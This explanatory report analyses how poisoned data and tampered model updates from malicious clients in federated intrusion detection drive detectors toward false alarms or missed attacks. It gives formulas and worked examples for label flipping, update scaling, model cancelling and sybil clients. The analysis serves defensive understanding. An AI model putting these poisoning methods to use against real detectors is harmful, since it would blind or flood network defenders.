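# Data poisoning and model update poisoning in federated intrusion detection, and the false alarms they cause

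## What is a federated intrusion detector, and what counts as a false alarm?

Federated intrusion detection lets several organisations or home gateways train one shared detector of network attacks while keeping their traffic records to themselves. Each participant, called a client, trains on its own traffic and sends the resulting model parameters to a central server, which averages them into a global model and sends it back to every client. Because a client controls its data and what it sends, a malicious one can corrupt the shared detector. Mármol Campos, Fernández Saura and colleagues (2021) warned in *Evaluating Federated Learning for Intrusion Detection in Internet of Things* that this could cause false alarms. How serious these would be depends on how the detector behaves without tampering and how many false alarms its operators can tolerate.

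### Classifiers and anomaly detectors

An intrusion detection system is hardware or software that monitors a computer or network for unauthorised activity and issues a warning when it finds any. *Federated Learning for Intrusion Detection System* (Agrawal, Sarkar and colleagues, 2021) separates host-based systems, which monitor the logs and user actions of a single machine, from network-based ones, which examine the traffic between machines. Traditional systems compare traffic with a library of signatures, which are patterns from past attacks, so they miss any attack that nobody has catalogued. Machine learning systems replace the library with a trained model, which can be a classifier or an anomaly detector.

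A classifier learns from traffic labelled benign or attack. *Federated Learning for Malware Detection in IoT Devices* (Rey, Sánchez Sánchez and colleagues, 2021) builds one from N-BaIoT, a public collection of traffic from nine internet-connected devices, such as doorbells, cameras and a thermostat, recorded both in normal operation and while infected with the botnet malware Mirai or BASHLITE. Each example describes one packet by 115 numbers, mostly statistics on the size, count and timing of recent traffic over windows from a tenth of a second to a minute. A neural network turns these numbers into a single output, attack or benign. Training adjusts the network's parameters so that its outputs match the labels as often as possible, so the classifier learns to flag whatever is labelled an attack.

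An anomaly detector needs no attack examples. It learns a model of normal traffic and raises an alarm when traffic departs too far from that model. Rey and colleagues used an autoencoder, a network that compresses the 115 numbers to 29 and then tries to reconstruct the original 115. They trained it only on benign packets, so it reconstructs those well and unfamiliar ones badly, and the reconstruction error can measure how unusual a packet is. They set the alarm threshold to the mean error plus one standard deviation, calculated on a second set of benign packets not used in training. In the federated version, each client computes its own threshold and the server averages these too.

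*DÏoT* (Nguyen, Marchal and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that runs on home and small-office gateways. It treats packets as symbols in a language and estimates how probable each packet is given the ones before it. A packet with a probability below 1% counts as anomalous. Because benign traffic also contains noise, the system raises an alarm only when the share of anomalous packets in a window of consecutive packets exceeds a second threshold.

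Anomaly detectors can catch attacks that no one has seen before, but they usually raise false alarms too. Agrawal and colleagues attribute these to the difficulty of modelling normal behaviour when traffic is heavy and keeps changing. Nguyen and colleagues say the false alarm rate often makes anomaly detection unusable in practice, although their own system, which has a separate model for each type of device, raised no false alarms in a smart-home trial.

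Rey and colleagues ran both types, a classifier and an autoencoder, on the same devices. When trained by plain averaging, both caught more than 99.9% of the attack packets from devices that had taken part in the training. The classifier wrongly flagged between 0.08% and 0.22% of benign packets (on data that were 95% benign), and the autoencoder about 5%. The comparison is imperfect because the classifier had ten times as many samples per device. The autoencoder's false alarm rate also depended on its threshold, which was set one standard deviation above the mean. A threshold at that level will usually flag some benign traffic, and since 99.98% of attack packets scored above it, there was probably room to raise it.

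### One round of training

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced the term federated learning in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They wanted to train models on the data on mobile phones without collecting it, because it is private and bulky. Nguyen and colleagues give another reason to use federated learning on gateways, which is that a smart plug or a temperature sensor produces so little traffic that a single household can hardly gather enough to model it.

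Training proceeds in rounds. The server sends the current global model, which is in effect a long list of parameters, to the clients it has selected. Each client trains that model on its own traffic by stochastic gradient descent. It takes a small batch $b$ of examples, computes the loss $\ell$ (a measure of how wrong the model's outputs are), and moves the parameters $w$ a short step in the direction that reduces the loss:

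$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla \ell(w; b)$$

where $\eta$, the learning rate, sets the length of the step. After one or more passes through its data the client sends its model update to the server, either as the new parameters or as the change from the old ones. The server combines the updates, and the next round starts from the result. Mármol Campos and colleagues ran 300 such rounds for their detector.

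The combining rule of McMahan and colleagues, FedAvg, is a weighted mean. For a round in which every client takes part it reads

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^{k}$$

Here $t$ is the round number, $K$ is the number of clients, and $k$ is one of those clients. Client $k$ starts from the global model $w_t$ and returns the parameters $w_{t+1}^{k}$. It has $n_k$ training examples, all clients together have $n$, and $w_{t+1}$ is the new global model. When all clients have the same number of examples, as in the experiments of Rey and colleagues, each client's weight is $1/K$.

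The server applies the rule to every parameter separately. Suppose three clients hold 6,000, 3,000 and 1,000 flows (a flow is a record of one exchange between two machines) and return the values 0.2, 0.4 and 1.0 for the same parameter. The new global value is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 1.0 = 0.34. Without the smallest client, it would have been 0.27. A small weight reduces a client's influence but doesn't limit it, because the client can return an arbitrarily large value.

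Averaging the parameters of separately trained neural networks does not always work. McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of networks on separate samples of handwritten digits and averaged their parameters. The averaged network performed badly when the two had started from different random parameters, but when they had started from the same ones, it did better on the full dataset than either network alone. This is a reason for the server to send every client the same model at the start of each round.

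The server receives each update as a list of numbers and cannot check it against the client's traffic, because federated learning is designed to keep that traffic on the client. Rey and colleagues note that this privacy makes it hard to check whether a client's model matches its local data. *Personalized federated learning-based intrusion detection system* (Thein, Shiraishi and Morii, 2024) adds that the server has no control over how a client trains. The server also relies on the client to report the count $n_k$.

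Updates leak some information about the training data. McMahan and colleagues describe a simple language model whose update would reveal exactly which words a phone's user had typed, though they expect a dense network's update, summed over many examples, to reveal much less. But a server that recovered some of a client's traffic this way would still not know whether the client had labelled it correctly.

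### Clients with different traffic

An honest client can send an unusual update because its data differ from other clients' data. One home gateway may serve a camera and a thermostat, while another serves only a smart plug. Attackers may scan one company's servers every night and leave another company alone. McMahan and colleagues treat such differences as a defining feature of the federated setting. Data that vary in this way are called non-IID ("not independent and identically distributed").

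Mármol Campos and colleagues show how unevenly attacks can be distributed across clients. They split ToN_IoT, a public dataset of labelled traffic, by destination address, giving each of ten clients the traffic for one address. One client had 217,737 flows, all benign. Two others had two attack flows each, out of 763,518 and 519,806 flows. Another had only 2,794 benign flows out of 424,531.

Each client's training moves the model towards the parameters that suit its own data, which is called client drift. Thein and colleagues describe how, with clients like these, plain averaging can then produce parameters far from those that would suit all the traffic together. A client with hardly any benign flows can greatly reduce its loss by flagging everything, even though nobody has poisoned its data or its update.

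This variety also makes federation worthwhile. Rey and colleagues gave each of eight clients the traffic of one device and kept a ninth device out of training as a test. Autoencoders that clients trained alone flagged about 40% of the ninth device's benign packets, while the federated autoencoder flagged 7% to 8%. Its detection rate on that device was also higher, at 99.98% compared with 88% for the autoencoders trained alone. When no one is poisoning the training, federation can therefore cut false alarms by a factor of five, at least for an anomaly detector used on a device it wasn't trained on.

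### Four outcomes and five measures

Intrusion detection treats "attack" as the positive class, so each flow has one of four possible outcomes. A true positive (TP) is an attack that the detector flags, and a true negative (TN) is benign traffic that it doesn't flag. A false positive (FP), or false alarm, is benign traffic that it flags. A false negative (FN), or missed intrusion, is an attack that it doesn't flag. Some detectors, including that of Mármol Campos and colleagues, also name the type of attack. For these detectors, a benign flow labelled as any type of attack is a false alarm, but an attack labelled as the wrong type is neither a false alarm nor a missed intrusion.

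| Measure | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm rate | FP / (FP + TN) | share of benign traffic that the detector flags; one minus the true negative rate |
| Detection rate, or recall | TP / (TP + FN) | share of attacks that it flags |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | share of alarms that are real |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | a single score that is high only when precision and recall both are |
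| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN) | share of all answers that are right |

Accuracy counts missed attacks and false alarms together, so how much each can affect the score depends on the shares of attack and benign samples in the test data. *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (Apurba, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) cites a dataset in which 97.47% of flows are benign. A detector that labels every flow benign is 97.47% accurate on that dataset but catches no attacks. In the original N-BaIoT dataset, 92.13% of samples are attacks, so a detector that flags everything would be about 92% accurate with a false alarm rate of 100%. Ruined models like these, which give every input the same answer, are called constant predictors.

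The two constant predictors are hard to tell apart by accuracy on a more evenly mixed test set. About 47% of the traffic that Thein and colleagues used is attack traffic, so a detector that flags everything has an accuracy of 0.47 and one that flags nothing has 0.53. Both figures appear in their results, and the F1 scores beside them (0.64 and 0) distinguish the two failures. But F1 does not include true negatives, and a detector that flags everything would reach an F1 of 0.96 on the original N-BaIoT mix. Only the false alarm rate or the true negative rate directly measures how much benign traffic a detector flags.

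### Why small false alarm rates matter

Outside test sets, attacks are a small share of traffic. Apurba and colleagues describe millions of flows a day in a modern enterprise network. If 0.1% of one million flows are attacks, there are 1,000 attack flows and 999,000 benign ones. A detector that catches 99% of the attacks produces 990 real alarms. If its false alarm rate is 0.1%, it also produces 999 false alarms, so an alarm is about as likely to be false as real. At a false alarm rate of 2%, it produces 19,980 false alarms, and fewer than 5% of all its alarms are real.

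| Detector | Real alarms | Missed intrusions | False alarms | Accuracy | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detects 99%, false alarm rate 0.1% | 990 | 10 | 999 | 99.90% | 49.8% | 0.66 |
| Detects 99%, false alarm rate 2% | 990 | 10 | 19,980 | 98.00% | 4.7% | 0.09 |
| Detects 90%, false alarm rate 0.1% | 900 | 100 | 999 | 99.89% | 47.4% | 0.62 |
| Never raises an alarm | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 99.90% | undefined | 0 |

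An attacker who raised the false alarm rate from 0.1% to 2% would lower accuracy by less than two percentage points, but operators would get twenty false alarms for every real one. An attacker who made the detector miss ten times as many intrusions would lower accuracy by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. Of the four detectors, the one that never raises an alarm has the highest accuracy, by a very small margin.

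This is the base-rate argument, and it comes from Stefan Axelsson, then a computer scientist at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg. In the full version of 2000, Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, wrote $I$ for an intrusion and $A$ for an alarm, and used Bayes' theorem to get the probability that an alarm is real:

$$P(I \mid A) = \frac{P(I)\,P(A \mid I)}{P(I)\,P(A \mid I) + P(\neg I)\,P(A \mid \neg I)}$$

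$P(A \mid I)$ is the detection rate and $P(A \mid \neg I)$ the false alarm rate. Since $P(\neg I)$ is close to 1 and $P(I)$ is tiny, the share of alarms that are real depends mostly on the false alarm rate. Axelsson's example was a small installation with a million log records a day and two intrusions, each touching ten records, so $P(I)$ is 2 in 100,000. With perfect detection and a false alarm rate of 0.001%, two-thirds of alarms are real. If the detection rate drops to 70%, that share falls only to 58%. If the false alarm rate rises to 0.1% with detection still perfect, it falls to about 2%.

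By that standard the autoencoder's 5% looks far too high, since it would mean about 50,000 false alarms a day on the million-flow network. But Rey and colleagues scored single packets. A rule like that of Nguyen and colleagues, which waits for several anomalous packets in a window, would produce far fewer alarms from the same packet scores if the errors are scattered. Even so, the figure shows that an anomaly detector may have little room for more false alarms even before anyone attacks it.

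Axelsson acknowledged that his inputs were assumptions. He had no good figures for how often intrusions happen, and nobody had tested how security staff respond to false alarms. He relied instead on research on operators of power stations and paper mills, which suggested that most people have stopped trusting an alarm system by the time half its alarms are false. If security staff react the same way, false alarms also cause missed intrusions, because staff ignore the alarm when the detector flags a real attack.

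## How does poisoning a client's data differ from poisoning its model update?

Data poisoning and model update poisoning differ in when the attacker acts. In data poisoning, the attacker corrupts a client's traffic records or their labels before training, and the client then trains correctly on the corrupted data. In model update poisoning, the attacker acts during or after training and makes the client send parameters that honest training would not have produced from any data. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Kairouz, McMahan and colleagues, 2019) makes the same distinction, between altering the datasets that clients train on and altering the updates they send.

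Suppose a home gateway has recorded a thermostat's routine messages to its manufacturer. An attacker can poison the data by relabeling those messages as attacks before the gateway trains on them. The attacker can instead poison the update by leaving the labels alone and multiplying the gateway's gradients by a negative number, so that each training step moves the model in the wrong direction. Rey and colleagues call this second method the gradient factor attack.

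### What the attacker has to control

A data poisoner only needs access to something that feeds the training. Rey and colleagues note that an outsider who controls any part of an honest client's data pipeline can corrupt what the client learns from, so they consider data poisoning more likely than model update poisoning. In *BRFID*, Muallem, Kausar and colleagues (2026) describe an insider, or a participant compromised through its supply chain, whose labelling process someone has tampered with.

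Which data an attacker can corrupt depends on what they have access to. In Rey and colleagues' design, the clients are base stations or access points that record the traffic of devices on the same network. An attacker who hacks a camera behind such an access point can make it send any packets they choose, and some of these may end up in the training data. But the attacker can't directly choose the packets' labels, so to flip labels they need access to the person or program that assigns them. An anomaly detector trains without labels, so the camera's packets might be enough to poison it.

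To poison an update, an attacker needs control of the client's training software or of the message it sends. Kairouz and colleagues mention that an attacker could also intercept the update on its way to the server, though they mostly assume direct control of the client. Such control is harder to get than the ability to poison data, and they expect that an attacker may be able to poison the data of many more clients than it could make send tampered updates, especially when the clients are a large population of phones or home devices.

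Kairouz and colleagues say that in a federation of a few organisations, a single malicious client could have an enormous effect. Since most clients take part in every round, they say, it could also adjust its data or its updates as training goes on. A malicious organisation controls its own labels and software, so it can poison either its data or its model updates.

### What the attacker has to know

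Label flipping requires very little knowledge. In Muallem and colleagues' experiment, the attacker has access to its own training data but knows nothing about the global model's parameters, the rule that combines the updates or the other clients' traffic.

Update poisoning attacks differ in the data and knowledge they require. The gradient factor attack needs some real traffic, because the client has to compute a gradient before reversing it. Rey and colleagues also describe a model cancelling attack, which tries to set every parameter of the global model to zero and needs no traffic. The malicious clients do have to know their own number and the total number of clients, since they choose their values to cancel out the honest clients' values. An attacker who can also see the honest clients' updates can be subtler and send a harmful update of about the same size and spread as theirs.

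Every malicious client already has much of this knowledge because it receives the current global model, but it can't see the other clients' data. According to *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020), federated attackers may completely control their own data, labels and updates, but they see only a small part of the training data.

### What the server sees

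The server receives a list of numbers whether a client's data or its model update was poisoned. Some tampered lists are easy to spot. Rey and colleagues say the model cancelling attack is not stealthy at all, because its values differ so much from normal ones in direction and size.

A data poisoner's update is the genuine result of training, which makes it harder to challenge. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, note that such a participant could hand over its whole dataset and prove that all its calculations were correct. Kairouz and colleagues suggest that clients might one day have to supply such proofs, using secure hardware or cryptography that keeps the data hidden. For an intrusion detector, such a proof could rule out many tampered updates. It could perhaps also show that the traffic records were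 genuine, but not that their labels were correct.

Some federated systems use secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that protects privacy by masking each client's update before it leaves the client. Goldblum and colleagues point out that the server then cannot screen individual updates for signs of corruption, whichever attack caused it.

### Three ways to flip labels

Rey and colleagues define three label-flipping attacks on a classifier, each with its own aim. In their poisoning experiments 95% of the data were benign. For a client with 1,000 training packets in that proportion, flipping every label that the attack applies to has these effects:

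| Attack | Labels changed | Labels after the attack | Attacker's aim for the global model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign-to-attack flipping | 950 | 1,000 attack | True negative rate of 0: all benign traffic causes false alarms |
| Attack-to-benign flipping | 50 | 1,000 benign | Detection rate of 0: all attacks get through |
| Flipping all labels | 1,000 | 950 attack, 50 benign | Accuracy of 0: every answer is wrong |

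An attacker can also flip only some of these labels. The last column lists the effect the attacker wants, but one poisoned client among eight may have a much weaker effect.

The warning about false alarms fits benign-to-attack flipping. Rey and colleagues say that a detector ruined in this way would raise false alarms constantly and could be very disturbing for its users. If it still caught every attack, it would be a constant predictor, labeling all traffic as an attack. Flipping all labels is meant to produce a detector that raises an alarm only when nothing is wrong. Rey and colleagues tested only this attack, on the grounds that it combines the other two, so their results can't show what benign-to-attack flipping does by itself.

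The label counts in the table would not necessarily look suspicious, even to someone who could see them, because some honest clients in the study by Mármol Campos and colleagues had labels about as one-sided. Flipping attack labels to benign also takes few changes when attacks are rare, in this case 50 labels out of 1,000.

Muallem and colleagues flip a random share of one client's labels, regardless of class. They say the resulting local model learns to treat attack traffic as benign. But only about a fifth of the traffic in their dataset is attack traffic, so unless the malicious client's data had a very different proportion, most of the flipped labels changed from benign to attack.

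### One class, every class or a few chosen inputs

Researchers often divide poisoning attacks into targeted and untargeted ones, but define the terms differently. Rey and colleagues call an attack targeted if it flips the labels of one class and untargeted if it flips both. For Kairouz and colleagues, an untargeted attack lowers the model's overall accuracy, while a targeted attack, or backdoor, changes its behaviour on a minority of examples and keeps its overall accuracy high.

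The same attack can be targeted under one definition and untargeted under the other. If 95% of the data are benign, a benign-to-attack attack that succeeded completely would reduce a detector's accuracy to 5%, even if the detector still caught every attack. Rey and colleagues would call this targeted, but it is plainly untargeted under the definition of Kairouz and colleagues. An attack-to-benign attack that succeeded completely would leave accuracy at 95%, which looks much more like a targeted attack under that definition. Kairouz and colleagues concede that there is a continuum between targeted and untargeted attacks. For a detector, it is more useful to state which class the attacker wants it to misclassify.

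A backdoor affects fewer inputs than an attack on a whole class. A backdoored detector might let through the traffic of one piece of malware, or any flow with a certain pattern of packet sizes, and classify everything else correctly. Goldblum and colleagues use the term only for attacks in which the attacker later adds a trigger to the input. Kairouz and colleagues also include "semantic" backdoors, which need no trigger, such as a model learning to label every green car a bird. An attacker can plant a backdoor through the data or through the update.

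Most intruders would presumably use a backdoor to get their own traffic past the detector, which causes missed intrusions. Under the same definition, a backdoor could also cause false alarms, for example by making the detector flag one company's nightly backups as an attack. That company would get an alarm every night, although the overall false alarm rate might hardly change.

### Is data poisoning just a kind of update poisoning?

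Rey and colleagues remark that data poisoning could count as a subset of update poisoning, since training on wrong data produces a wrong model. Kairouz and colleagues make the same argument and conclude that any defence against arbitrary updates can also be used against poisoned data. The argument is correct about outcomes, because an attacker who controls the client's software could send any update that a poisoned dataset would produce.

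The reverse doesn't follow, because a data poisoner has to work through honest training, and honest training limits how far the update can go. The simplest classifier that Rey and colleagues considered has no hidden layers and takes 115 features, each scaled to between 0 and 1. Let $x$ be a packet's features, $y$ its label (1 for attack, 0 for benign) and $p$ the detector's estimate of the probability that it is an attack. With the usual logistic loss, and leaving out small terms such as the bias, the gradient for this packet is

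$$\nabla \ell = (p - y)\,x, \qquad \|\nabla \ell\| \le \|x\| \le \sqrt{115} \approx 10.7$$

The bound holds for either label, because $p - y$ always lies between −1 and 1. A client that takes $s$ steps at a learning rate $\eta$ can therefore move the parameters by at most $10.7\,\eta s$, however many labels an attacker flips. An attacker who poisons the model update can ignore $\eta$, $s$ and the gradient, and send parameters a million times larger.

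Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, base their analysis on a limit of this kind. They define label poisoning as an attack in which some clients have wrong labels but follow the training protocol exactly, and they assume that for every poisoned client $k$ and all parameters $w$

$$\|\nabla \tilde f_k(w) - \nabla f(w)\| \le A$$

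Here $\tilde f_k$ is the client's average loss on its poisoned data, $f$ is the average loss of the honest clients, and $A$ is a fixed number. Peng and colleagues prove that this holds for softmax regression, which extends the linear classifier above to several classes, and find in experiments that it also holds for neural networks. It does not hold for clients that can send any update they like. This difference affects the choice of defence, because they show that plain averaging can withstand flipped labels better than robust aggregation when the clients' data are uneven enough.

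This limit doesn't account for invented records. An attacker who poisons data can add them as well as relabel real ones, which raises the client's weight under FedAvg. In the earlier example of three clients, 9,000 invented flows would raise the smallest client's weight from 10% to 53% (10,000 of 19,000 flows). The client may also train for more steps. Its weight still can't exceed 100%, and a server that weighted all clients equally would remove the advantage in weight.

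Kairouz and colleagues conjectured in 2019 that update poisoning can be proved stronger than data poisoning, but they knew of no formal result. *A Field Guide to Federated Optimization* (2021) likewise says that data poisoning may be strictly weaker, because one malicious client can compromise the whole training process through its updates, while it may take many clients to do serious damage through their data.

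Farhadkhani and colleagues then proved that poisoning data can be as powerful as poisoning updates in personalised federated learning, where each participant keeps its own model alongside the global one. If an attacker can steer the global model to a target by sending a sequence of false gradients that converges, some poisoned dataset can also bring the model as close to that target as the attacker wants. The proof replaces the false gradients with a single false local model, then constructs enough data for honest training to produce that model.

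This result is a real objection to calling data poisoning the weaker attack, but it depends on conditions that a federated intrusion detector will often not meet. The loss must be convex, which rules out the usual neural networks with hidden layers. The system must give each participant the model it prefers once it supplies enough data, whereas plain averaging gives everyone the same model. The attacker must also be free to invent the dataset. An attacker who can only flip labels on traffic that a client has recorded lacks that freedom, so the limit that honest training imposes still applies.

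### Different names for the same attacks

Mármol Campos and colleagues describe data poisoning as adding false training data or modifying a client's existing data, such as its labels. They say update poisoning focuses on "changing the global model instead of the local training dataset". These descriptions compare what a data poisoner tampers with to what an update poisoner wants to change. But a data poisoner also wants to change the global model, and an update poisoner can change it only through what a client sends.

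In the next sentence, they warn about false alarms from both attacks. They attribute these to "misclassification of benign/malicious traffic", a phrase that also covers missed intrusions. They cite only a 2020 workshop paper by Nguyen, Rieger, Miettinen and Sadeghi for this.

Researchers disagree about whether label flipping is data poisoning or model poisoning. Muallem and colleagues call it "label-flipping model poisoning" and describe the client that does it as Byzantine, a term that usually means a participant able to send anything. *Towards Attack-tolerant Federated Learning via Critical Parameter Analysis* (2023) also lists label flipping under model poisoning, next to an attack that sends random noise instead of an update. *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (Nguyen, Bettinelli and colleagues, 2026) treats it as data poisoning, as do Rey and colleagues.

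The broader use of "model poisoning" makes sense if all poisoned data lead to poisoned updates, but it groups data poisoning, where honest training limits what the attacker can send, with attacks that have no such limit. In this report, label flipping always counts as data poisoning, even if a cited paper calls it something else. Update poisoning refers only to cases where a client sends something its training would not have produced.

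## How do flipped labels push the global model towards false alarms?

When a malicious client relabels its benign flows as attacks, its training raises the attack probability that the model gives such flows. The honest clients' training lowers it, and plain averaging combines the two changes. The probability settles where they cancel out, at a level that depends mainly on how much of that kind of traffic the malicious client supplies. The formulas and worked examples here are original calculations from the loss function unless a source is cited, and they are not measurements of a real detector.

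### The effect of one flipped label

Take a classifier with one output. For each flow it computes a raw score $z$, which can be any number, and a sigmoid function turns this into an attack probability $p$ between 0 and 1. Training usually minimises the logistic loss $\ell$, also called cross-entropy, with the label $y$ again 1 for an attack and 0 for benign traffic:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad \ell = -y\log p-(1-y)\log(1-p), \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z}=p-y$$

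Each training step moves the raw score in the direction opposite to this derivative. Suppose the model gives a benign flow a probability of 0.05. With the correct label, the derivative is 0.05, so training lowers the score slightly. With a flipped label, it is 0.05 − 1 = −0.95, so training raises the score, and the push is 19 times as strong as with the correct label. The gradients for the model's parameters differ by the same ratio, because each is $p-y$ multiplied by a factor that doesn't depend on the label.

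One client with the flipped label therefore offsets nineteen honest clients that have the same flow, since 19 × 0.05 = 0.95. When a detector already classifies a flow correctly, correct labels change it little, but a wrong label produces a large error for training to correct.

This advantage shrinks as the attack raises the probability, and at 0.5 a flipped label and a correct one have equal and opposite effects. With one flipping client for every nineteen honest ones, the probability stays at 0.05. With one for every seven, it rises to 0.125 and stops there, because the honest clients' combined effect (7 × 0.125) then equals the malicious client's (1 − 0.125).

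### From one flow to a share of the traffic

A detector can't separate flows whose features are identical. If a share $q$ of such flows are attacks, the loss is lowest when the detector gives all of them the probability $q$. Now let the attacker supply a share $a$ of the benign flows of this kind and flip the labels of a fraction $r$ of them. The share labelled as attacks, and so the probability that the detector learns, becomes

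$$\tilde q = q + (1-q)\,a\,r$$

This is a special case of a formula in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) that covers wrong labels in both directions. Because the formula allows the chance of a wrong label to vary by input, it also applies to an attacker who flips only one device's labels.

*Classification with imperfect training labels* (2018) distinguishes the classifier that makes the fewest errors on the true labels from the one that makes the fewest on the corrupted labels. Training on poisoned data moves a detector towards the second, so it may fit its training labels as well as any model could and still raise false alarms.

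Benign-to-attack flipping never lowers $\tilde q$, so by this formula the detector misses no additional attacks. $\tilde q$ increases the most for clearly benign traffic, where $q$ is near 0. An attacker has little reason to keep $r$ low because, as Goldblum and colleagues point out, federated attackers don't need plausible labels when nobody else can see their data.

### One malicious client among eight

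Suppose eight clients have equal amounts of the same mix of traffic and one of them flips all its benign labels. Then $a$ is 1/8, $r$ is 1, and clearly benign traffic gets a probability of 0.125. If the detector raises an alarm above 0.5, clearly benign traffic still doesn't trigger it. The flipped labels add alarms only for traffic with $q$ between 0.43 and 0.5. If the operators set the threshold at 0.1 to catch more intrusions, the detector flags all traffic.

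| Malicious clients out of eight | Probability for clearly benign traffic | Flagged at a threshold of 0.5 | Flagged at a threshold of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | $q$ above 0.50 | $q$ above 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.125 | $q$ above 0.43 | all traffic |
| 2 | 0.25 | $q$ above 0.33 | all traffic |
| 3 | 0.375 | $q$ above 0.20 | all traffic |
| 4 | 0.5 | $q$ above 0 | all traffic |

An attacker can move down this table by registering several fake clients, known as sybils. Goldblum and colleagues cite two early studies of label flipping by groups of sybils.

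The number of false alarms one malicious client causes at a threshold of 0.5 depends on how much benign traffic scores just below 0.5. A detector that separates benign traffic from attacks well, as Rey and colleagues' untampered classifier did, should have little benign traffic in that range.

Attacks make up nearly half of the training traffic with $q$ between 0.43 and 0.5, but they are usually far rarer in live traffic than in training data. If half the training flows are attacks and only 0.1% of live flows are, a live flow with $q$ = 0.45 has less than a 0.1% chance of being an attack, so nearly all the extra alarms would be false.

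When the attacker has the same share of every kind of traffic, the flows keep the same ranking, because a higher $q$ still gives a higher $\tilde q$. Operators with some correctly labelled traffic could then raise the threshold and recover the original decisions. This doesn't work when the attacker's share varies between kinds of traffic.

### One client with all the data on a device

The formula uses the attacker's share of one kind of traffic, which can be very large even for a small client if that traffic is unusual. Suppose the malicious client is the only one that owns a certain model of thermostat and labels all its traffic as attacks. Then $a$ and $r$ are both 1, so $\tilde q$ is 1 whatever the true value of $q$. The global model flags that thermostat at every client, including an honest one that buys it after the training. At a threshold of 0.5, the attacker needs only more than half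 of the thermostat's data.

If the thermostat produces 1% of benign traffic, the overall false alarm rate rises by at most one percentage point, even though its owners get an alarm for everything it sends.

This only works if the model can tell the thermostat's traffic from that of other devices. If the honest clients' smart plugs send similar messages with correct labels, the model treats them as the same kind of traffic, and the attacker's share of that traffic falls.

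Splitting the data by device or by address, as Rey and colleagues and Mármol Campos and colleagues did, gives every client a near-monopoly of this sort. Peng and colleagues took this to an extreme in their most uneven test, which used images and gave each of ten clients all the training examples of one class. One client mislabeled its examples, so the model saw no correct example of that class. With ten classes of about equal size, losing one would lower accuracy by about ten percentage points. The attack lowered accuracy under plain averaging and all four robust rules they tried, though plain averaging did best. When they spread the data evenly, their neural networks stayed close to the accuracy of untampered training under nearly every rule.

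### Flipping attack labels to benign

If the attacker flips attack labels instead, the formula becomes

$$\tilde q = q\,(1-a\,r)$$

where $a$ is now the attacker's share of the attack traffic of that kind. With one malicious client among eight, the probability for a clear attack falls from 1 to 0.875. At a threshold of 0.5 the detector newly misses attacks among traffic with $q$ between 0.5 and 0.57. Since no probability rises, there are no new false alarms, and some existing ones disappear.

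A client that flips all its labels makes both changes at once. If its share of benign and attack traffic is the same, the result is

$$\tilde q = a + (1-2a)\,q$$

With $a$ = 1/8, this compresses every probability into the range from 0.125 to 0.875 and leaves 0.5 where it was. The effect of each attack then depends on the threshold:

| Alarm threshold | Benign-to-attack flipping | Attack-to-benign flipping | Flipping all labels |
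|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | flags everything | newly passes $q$ from 0.10 to 0.11 | flags everything |
| 0.5 | newly flags $q$ from 0.43 to 0.50 | newly passes $q$ from 0.50 to 0.57 | no change |
| 0.9 | newly flags $q$ from 0.89 to 0.90 | flags nothing | flags nothing |

A low threshold protects against missed intrusions but exposes the detector to false alarms, and a high threshold does the reverse. At the usual threshold of 0.5, even flipping all labels should not change the detector's decisions, as long as the clients have similar traffic and malicious ones are a minority. Any damage at that threshold must come from uneven client data or from something not included in the formula.

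If only one client has recorded a certain attack and it labels those flows benign, the global model learns to classify that attack as benign. This can take very few flipped labels if the client has recorded only a handful of attack flows, as some clients have in Mármol Campos and colleagues' split.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats federated training as if the server had pooled all the traffic and trained on it. This is exactly true when every client takes part in every round and makes a single gradient step on all its data. With $F_k$ as client $k$'s average loss, the weighted mean of the clients' results is

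$$\sum_{k}\frac{n_k}{n}\bigl(w-\eta\nabla F_k(w)\bigr)=w-\eta\nabla F(w), \qquad F(w)=\sum_k\frac{n_k}{n}F_k(w)$$

The right-hand side is one step on the pooled data. The same special case gives a limit on the damage. Let $\delta$ be the poisoned clients' share of the total weight, $f$ the honest clients' average loss and $\tilde f$ the poisoned clients' average loss. Training stops when the combined gradient is zero:

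$$(1-\delta)\nabla f+\delta\nabla\tilde f=0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \nabla f=\delta\,(\nabla f-\nabla\tilde f) \quad\Rightarrow\quad \|\nabla f\|^2\le\delta^2A^2$$

Peng and colleagues let $A$ be the limit on the distance between a poisoned gradient and the honest one. They prove that under plain averaging, an error of order $\delta^2A^2$ remains even when clients use random samples and momentum. Doubling the number of poisoned clients can therefore quadruple this error. But the error is measured as the squared gradient of the honest loss, which doesn't convert directly into a number of false alarms.

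Real clients usually take many training steps before they send an update, and that can weaken the attack. Suppose a model's only parameter is the raw score for one kind of benign traffic. Seven honest clients train until that score is −4, a probability of 0.018, and one malicious client trains until it is +4. The average is (7 × −4 + 4) / 8 = −3, a probability of 0.047. Pooled training would have given 0.125, so at a threshold of 0.1 the long local training would prevent the false alarms. In a network with several layers, averaging parameters is not the same as averaging scores, so the result could be better or worse.

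An attacker can also benefit from taking more local steps than any other client. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) reports a test on handwritten characters in which adding samples with flipped labels to a malicious client steadily increased both the size of its update and the loss. The extra samples were copies of existing ones with random noise added. Giving every client equal weight doesn't prevent this growth in the update.

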